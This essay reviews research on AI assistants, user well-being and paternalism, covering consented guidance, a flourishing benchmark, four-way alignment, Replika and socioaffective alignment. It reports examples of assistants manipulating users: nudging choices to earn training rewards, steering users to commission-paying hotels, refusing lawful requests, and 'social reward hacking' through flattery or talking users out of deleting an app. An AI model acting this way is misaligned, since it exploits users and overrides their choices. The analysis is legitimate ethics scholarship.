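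A simulation in the paper shows why checking matters. Artificial users moved around a grid looking for ways to meet needs such as food, safety and belonging. Some spent long hours on social media and got little from it, while others spent just as long but had found a supportive creative community there. A language model that saw only a summary of their activities judged that neither group was flourishing. When Lehman let the model interview the users about their experience, it consistently told the two groups apart.

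This is a good reason for an assistant to ask before it intervenes, especially when its concern rests on what is true of most people, but it doesn't show that asking will uncover mistakes users don't know they are making. A language model also played the users, working from a description of how each type experienced social media, and the unhappy ones readily said that they felt inadequate. Real people may not know that they feel this way, and Lehman stresses how hard it is for people to know themselves. If the assistant asked the architect, it might learn that she has worked like this before every competition and loved it, but it would be less likely to learn that her drawings get worse after midnight.

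For cases where nobody is sure what would help, Lehman also suggests that a system consult several credible conceptions of loving action, do what is common to all of them, and avoid anything that is deeply harmful under any one of them. Sleeping two hours a night for six weeks would presumably be harmful under all of them, while five hours might be harmful under only some, so the assistant would have grounds to be firm in the first case and deferential in the second. But because any one conception could be enough to rule out an action, adding a strict one would make the assistant more restrictive, and somebody would have to choose which conceptions to include.

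### Active support, with permission

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI systems to actively support flourishing, but they also see the danger of paternalism. They warn that a system with hidden values could push users towards a limited set of values and justify this as benevolence. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help align their actions with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Consented guidance is like hiring a lawyer for their judgment while keeping the final decision. The architect could choose an assistant that argues with her about sleep, and her colleague could choose one that just follows instructions.

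Laukkonen and colleagues call for active support, but like the 2024 report, they make help with personal growth depend on the user wanting it. They go further than the report in asking developers to train and test systems to provide this help. Both approaches face the same difficulty with consent. Someone who selects a personal growth setting on the first day can't know what it will involve, and the people who most need an assistant to disagree with them may be the least likely to select it.

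The paper proposes that communities as well as individuals should have a say in what a system aims for. This prevents one company from setting the goals for everyone, but an architect whose firm chose her assistant might face paternalism from her employer instead. Laukkonen and colleagues also accept that the standards of a role may sometimes override preferences, which again leaves open when an assistant may overrule its user.

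The capability approach, which Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, offers a different way to limit paternalism. Its proponents judge how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving, since both go hungry but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Joel Lehman counts the approach among the traditions that support Erich Fromm's view of love.

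An assistant built on this idea would ask whether the architect could sleep eight hours if she chose to. If she couldn't sleep that long and still finish her entry, it might help her request an extension or hand some drawings to a colleague, but leave the decision to her. This is less intrusive than trying to make her sleep, but it doesn't remove the problem. Six weeks of exhaustion could reduce what she can do afterwards, and someone has to decide how much her future options count against her present choice.

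### Putting a list of goods into a score

Developers have to answer these questions in writing. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has trained its models to follow a written constitution. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a specification can combine broad objectives with more detailed rules and ways to resolve conflicts between them, while a constitution supports broad principles better than deep personalisation. A broad principle of caring about well-being and respecting autonomy would not settle how an assistant should answer the architect, because the two considerations favour different answers.

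A benchmark has to be more exact. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on 1,229 questions about seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and regards religious community as a route to flourishing but not as one of its main components.

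Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people active in a church tend to flourish more broadly. That finding fits VanderWeele's view equally well, since faith could promote flourishing without being part of it. Their other reason, that many religious people see communion with God as central to flourishing, is more relevant. But it supports counting faith only for those people, and the benchmark counts it for everyone.

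The effect on the scores is considerable. A model's overall score is the geometric mean of its scores in the seven areas, so weakness in one area pulls down the whole:

$$S = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_7)^{1/7}$$

OpenAI's o3, the best of the models tested, scored 72 overall but only 43 on faith. Its other six scores alone would give it 78. Leaving out faith would not change the order of the top three models, because all the models did badly on it. Including faith therefore has less effect on which model ranks first than on how far they all seem to fall short of the benchmark's target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

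The scoring of free-text answers also bears on paternalism. A language model playing an expert in each area answers 25 yes-or-no questions about a response, and each "yes" adds or subtracts points. The positive weights add up to 30.25. Twelve of those points are for citing or matching the area's principles. Another point is for strongly encouraging or persuading the user to act in line with them, and a quarter of a point is for being persuasive. A response also earns points for acknowledging diverse values and disclosing uncertainty, but no question covers whether it leaves the decision to the user.

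Suppose two responses to the architect differ only in that one presses her to sleep more. The one that does could earn 1.25 extra points, which would raise its score out of 100 by almost four points, because the benchmark multiplies points by 100/32.5. Simply giving her the schedule would be risky, because a judge that considered this harmful would subtract 100 points, reducing the score to zero.

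Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet compared the automated judges with human experts, and that only a long-term study could show whether people flourish by following a model's advice. The models they tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The rubric is still a useful example of how goods on the same list can conflict. The benchmark defines character partly as the ability to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later, which is how the architect might describe her plan. A response that helped her could therefore lose points for health and gain them for character, and neither score would depend on which of the two she cares about more.

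## What do assistants and their developers owe users?

The company that builds an assistant wants to make money, and the assistant's actions can affect people other than its user. In chapter 5, Gabriel and Keeling therefore describe alignment as a "tetradic", or four-way, relationship between the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

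"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" lists eight failures, four of which harm the user. Suppose a retired teacher lets an assistant plan and book all her travel. The assistant might put its own goals ahead of hers. If training had rewarded it for completed bookings, it might nudge her towards package tours, which are easier to book, until she came to prefer them. It might favour the developer by steering her to hotels that pay the developer a commission. It might favour society by refusing to book a lawful trip because the government would rather people stayed at home. Or it might harm her without benefiting anyone, for example if a fault made it book her flight for the wrong month.

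Gabriel and Keeling count the gradual loss of mental skills as another harm that benefits nobody. That seems doubtful, because the developer could benefit from the user's dependence. For example, a teacher who can no longer plan a trip by herself is unlikely to cancel her subscription.

Gabriel and Keeling include society among the parties that an assistant can favour too much. Their example is a technology that unduly limits users' freedom for a collective goal such as national security. A developer therefore can't defend an assistant that overrides its user simply by pointing to a public benefit.

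Society also has claims, which the assistant must weigh against the user's well-being. If the assistant held a dozen refundable hotel rooms so that the teacher could choose at the last minute, that would suit her but leave other travellers without a bed. Gabriel and Keeling don't think that adding up benefits and harms will settle every conflict, because people also have rights. For example, the assistant shouldn't find out for the teacher where her former husband is staying, even if knowing would do her a lot of good.

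The four parties do not have equal claims. Strong privacy protections might please users but make an assistant commercially unviable by depriving its developer of valuable data. Gabriel and Keeling would not necessarily call such an assistant misaligned. They also assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing, so a user who frustrates an assistant's goals does not wrong it.

### Who decides what is disproportionate?

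This account depends almost entirely on the word "disproportionately". A developer may presumably charge for its assistant, even though every payment leaves the user poorer. It is less obvious whether the developer may also take a 10% commission on hotel bookings, or whether telling the user about the commission is enough. Gabriel and Keeling think intuition will often be enough to spot a failure. For a deeper answer, they look to principles that emerge from a fair process of public deliberation, because people disagree about values and can reasonably ask who gave the developer the right to decide. Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones.

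The philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy, is one candidate for such a process. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Participants behind the veil chose principles that prioritised the worst-off more often than participants who knew their position, and endorsed them more often on reflection. Greater concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. The studies are good evidence that the procedure changes what people choose, but they can't show that a whole society would accept the result.

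A fair choice of principles also leaves open how to apply them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that general principles rarely settle concrete cases, and that many of the judgments needed to apply them become visible only in a model's answers after release. A rule against exploiting users would not settle whether 10% is too much. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who rate model answers for training to judges, because both must interpret abstract principles that conflict. But the raters' discretion gets little scrutiny, whereas judges usually publish their reasons and higher courts can overrule them. This lack of scrutiny creates a risk of "alignment-washing", a false appearance of ethical compliance.

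Gabriel and Keeling share some of this worry. They note that developers often choose principles privately, and that raters may be quite unlike the people who will use the model. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more pessimistic. According to their research group, MINT, they argue that crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and training on a written constitution all fail to make a model's answers politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree. A fair process for choosing principles would therefore also need some public check on how developers interpret those principles.

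### What "helpful, honest and harmless" leaves out

A simpler and very influential standard is that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed it in 2021 and justified it by appeal to human interests. They argued that honesty, for example, is valuable because it makes an assistant more useful and prevents serious harm. They treated conflicts within one person as superficial, so that an assistant can always do what is best for the user's interests on balance.

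Gabriel and Keeling grant that the standard has worked well for chatbots, but object that it leaves "interests" undefined. Suppose the teacher has a weak heart and wants to trek in the Himalayas. Her health, enjoyment and sense of achievement are all plausibly among her interests, and balancing them requires deciding how much each one counts. Gabriel and Keeling add that the standard doesn't resolve conflicts between people, and gives little guidance on values such as justice and truth when people pursue them for their own sake.

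The objection about interests is fair, but it also applies to the 2024 report, which declines to choose a theory of well-being. Gabriel and Keeling's position is somewhat better because they don't assume that the right balance already exists for the assistant to find.

*A Matter of Principle?* (2025) takes the argument further. It argues that aligning AI with people's intentions, or with helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, is incomplete and justified in the wrong way, since neither approach takes seriously the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. Publicly endorsed principles, which in the 2024 report help to explain what "disproportionately" means, become the target of alignment itself, provided they result from fair processes. An assistant would then owe its user whatever those principles require. This settles who decides, but doesn't guarantee that the public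 will choose principles that protect users well. Even in a fair process, the public might pay little attention to the few people who are most attached to their assistants.

### Four values and four risks

Chapter 11 is more specific about what users can expect. Manzini and colleagues draw their four values from relationships between people and match each one to a risk.

| Value | Risk to the user | Main recommendations |
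|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Disturbing content or bad advice causes direct emotional or physical harm | Test for toxic output and factual errors before release, and monitor effects on users afterwards |
| Flourishing | The assistant limits the user's opportunities for personal growth | Study how far to personalise assistants, whether to limit time spent with them, and whether they should serve short-term wants or long-term interests |
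| Autonomy | Someone exploits the user's emotional dependence | Never design for dependence, test for it anyway, and give users a meaningful say in the assistant's decisions |
| Care | The user comes to depend on the assistant materially, but the developer makes no adequate commitment to the user's needs | Reduce the harm if the service ends, involve users in design, and work with experts |

A relationship between a user and an assistant can respect the value of benefit to the user without being beneficial all the time. It is open to objection on this ground only if it never helps the user or if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. Direct harm is the easiest risk to recognise. In 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner suggested a recipe for chlorine gas, though such failures often follow prompts written to provoke them.

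The recommendations on benefit and flourishing are mostly for further research, while those on autonomy and care are about how developers should behave. This may be because a developer has power over users who depend on its assistant.

### Dependence, and what happened to Replika

People can be harmlessly attached to an assistant, as a child is to a toy. Manzini and colleagues use the term "emotional dependence" for cases where a user finds it very difficult, or even impossible, to part with the assistant. They object to such dependence mainly because it makes people easy to manipulate or coerce. For example, someone who can't face losing their companion may reveal things about themselves they would otherwise keep private.

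Users may become dependent on an assistant even if its developer never wanted them to, because people respond to human-like behaviour largely involuntarily. But a developer can also encourage dependence, for instance by having the assistant tell users that it missed them. According to the chapter, developers should not do this, especially with children and lonely people, and could learn from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with emotional distance.

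Material dependence arises when giving up an assistant would cause the user practical difficulties. In the chapter's example, a visually impaired person decides not to register for a programme that helps people get around the city, because an assistant already does this. If the developer withdraws the assistant, that person has neither the assistant nor a place in the programme.

The report's main real-world example is Replika, a companion app made by Luka. In early 2023 the company discontinued some of its companions' features. Distressed users wrote that they had lost their best friend, or that their partner had "got a lobotomy". One argued that Replikas were not "trivial fungible goods", because Luka had designed them to meet specific emotional needs.

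Manzini and colleagues discuss the episode under material dependence because they consider love and companionship core human needs. But these users mostly described grief, which suggests that material and emotional dependence are hard to separate. In both, a developer can change or withdraw something that people have organised their lives around, with little harm to itself.

A developer may also have good reasons to change its product. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing replies unsuitable for children and the lack of age checks. Developers therefore can't be obliged to keep every feature for ever. The chapter recommends only that they take appropriate steps to reduce the harm if they have to discontinue a service. For a companion app, this might mean advance notice and a gradual transition.

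### Do developers have a duty of care?

Doctors and therapists have fiduciary duties, which require them to put the interests of the people in their care ahead of their own. A private company usually owes these duties mainly to its shareholders. Manzini and colleagues argue that assistants may become so capable that people depend on them in many areas, including for needs essential to a happy and productive life. The moral reasons for doctors' and therapists' duties would then plausibly apply to developers too.

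On this view, developers should pay attention to users' needs, take responsibility for meeting them, and make sure they are competent to do so. Competence is the strictest requirement, because a developer without the necessary expertise should not build the product at all, which could rule out many mental health apps.

Manzini and colleagues "do not argue" that the framework for professionals such as doctors applies directly to developers, and they propose no licence that a developer could lose. They also do not say what should happen when caring for users would cost shareholders money. A full fiduciary duty would be stricter than chapter 5 on this point. Under chapter 5, a company must not favour itself *disproportionately*, so it may still sacrifice some of its users' good for profit. A doctor, who does have a fiduciary duty, would betray a patient by prescribing a slightly worse drug because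 it paid a commission.

The case for such duties is stronger if companions often harm the people who rely on them. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. Participants answered questions about their lives and chose their primary use for the chatbots from a list that included productivity, entertainment and companionship, the researchers' term for social or relational use.

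People with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found that this use was consistently associated with lower well-being, particularly among people who used the chatbots intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and lacked strong support from other people.

Like *Living with AI Companions*, the survey can't show that companions made anyone worse off, because it compared people who had chosen how to use chatbots. Heavy use and self-disclosure could be signs of distress rather than causes of it. Stanford (2026) nevertheless made a causal claim when it announced that opening up to chatbots had made some people feel worse. The survey is still useful to developers because it identifies the users they should watch most closely.

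Claims that companions help people need the same caution. In Google's 2025 interview *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel*, Gabriel said there was a lot of evidence that companions could be beneficial, and mentioned users who reported better mental health and better interactions with others. Users who had a bad experience and left may be missing from such reports. Gabriel also wanted safeguards, probably including check-ins in which the assistant pushes back on certain things.

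### When the relationship changes the user

Tetradic alignment is about conflicts between parties, whereas Gabriel's later work with Hannah Rose Kirk of the Oxford Internet Institute looks at conflicts within one person. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI system can change both what someone wants and how they judge the system. Socioaffective alignment means aligning AI with people's goals while accounting for how the person and the AI influence each other.

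Kirk and colleagues call the main danger "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues to shape a person's preferences or perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or higher ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term psychological well-being. A system can do this by flattering users, or by trying to talk them out of deleting the app, as Replika's chatbots have done. Replika's chief executive has asked "how can you not fall in love with" a companion that is always there and never criticises.

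The paper relates these problems to three psychological needs. For competence, the question is whether a system should satisfy people now or challenge them for their later benefit. For autonomy, it is how people's choices can remain their own when the system helps shape them. For relatedness, a sense of belonging, it is when AI companionship supports human relationships and when it replaces them.

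Gabriel names these needs, which makes his account of well-being more definite than the one in chapter 6, but the needs can still conflict. Kirk and colleagues suggest that designers could add friction, making help slightly harder to get so that people keep their skills. The retired teacher might then stay better at planning journeys, but she could reasonably resent the friction if she hadn't asked for it.

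The paper also complicates the duty of care. Safety researchers want people to be able to modify an AI system or shut it down without resistance, but users who love an AI companion may resist any change to it, and they suffer when the change comes. The more attached a developer lets its users become, the more it will harm them when it has to fix a fault. Even developers who intend to treat their users well therefore have a strong reason to prevent dependence early.

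*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) lists relationships between people and machines as one of three areas in which capable agents raise new questions, along with safety and social coordination. The 2024 report's three lead authors and James Evans of the University of Chicago wrote it for a wider audience, and *Nature* published it in August 2025.

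### Can a company's own researchers bind it?

Most of the people who wrote the report worked for Google, which sells AI assistants. A sceptic may say that Google will follow their advice only when doing so costs the company little.

Google trains its models not to pretend to be people partly because of Gabriel's work, according to TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises the Guardian's 2026 profile of him. This training addresses one source of emotional dependence, but it is hard to know how much credit the report deserves, since Askell and colleagues had already asked for the same thing in 2021. The training also probably costs Google much less than making an assistant that people use less often. The profile describes heavy commercial pressure as well. Much of Google's future now depends on DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called the AI race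 "wartime".

Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy for responsible AI and co-wrote the 2024 report, compared her job to making a knife safer. The maker can't control how people use it but can cover the blade and warn them. The comparison understates what a developer owes, because the developer of an online assistant, unlike a knife maker, can go on changing the product after release, as Luka did, and can see much of what happens to its users.

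The sceptic's objection does not refute the report's arguments, which would be just as good or bad if a university had published them. Outsiders can also use the report's standards to criticise Google. But the objection does show that a company can publish a standard without being bound by it. Manzini and colleagues accept much of this in chapter 12, where they warn of "ethics washing" and argue that well-placed trust requires third-party governance as well as good design and good practices within companies. The Replika case supports them, since Italy's regulator could give Luka orders, unlike the users who depended on the app. Yet the regulator acted to protect personal data and children, and nobody with similar authority was responsible for the adults who grieved.
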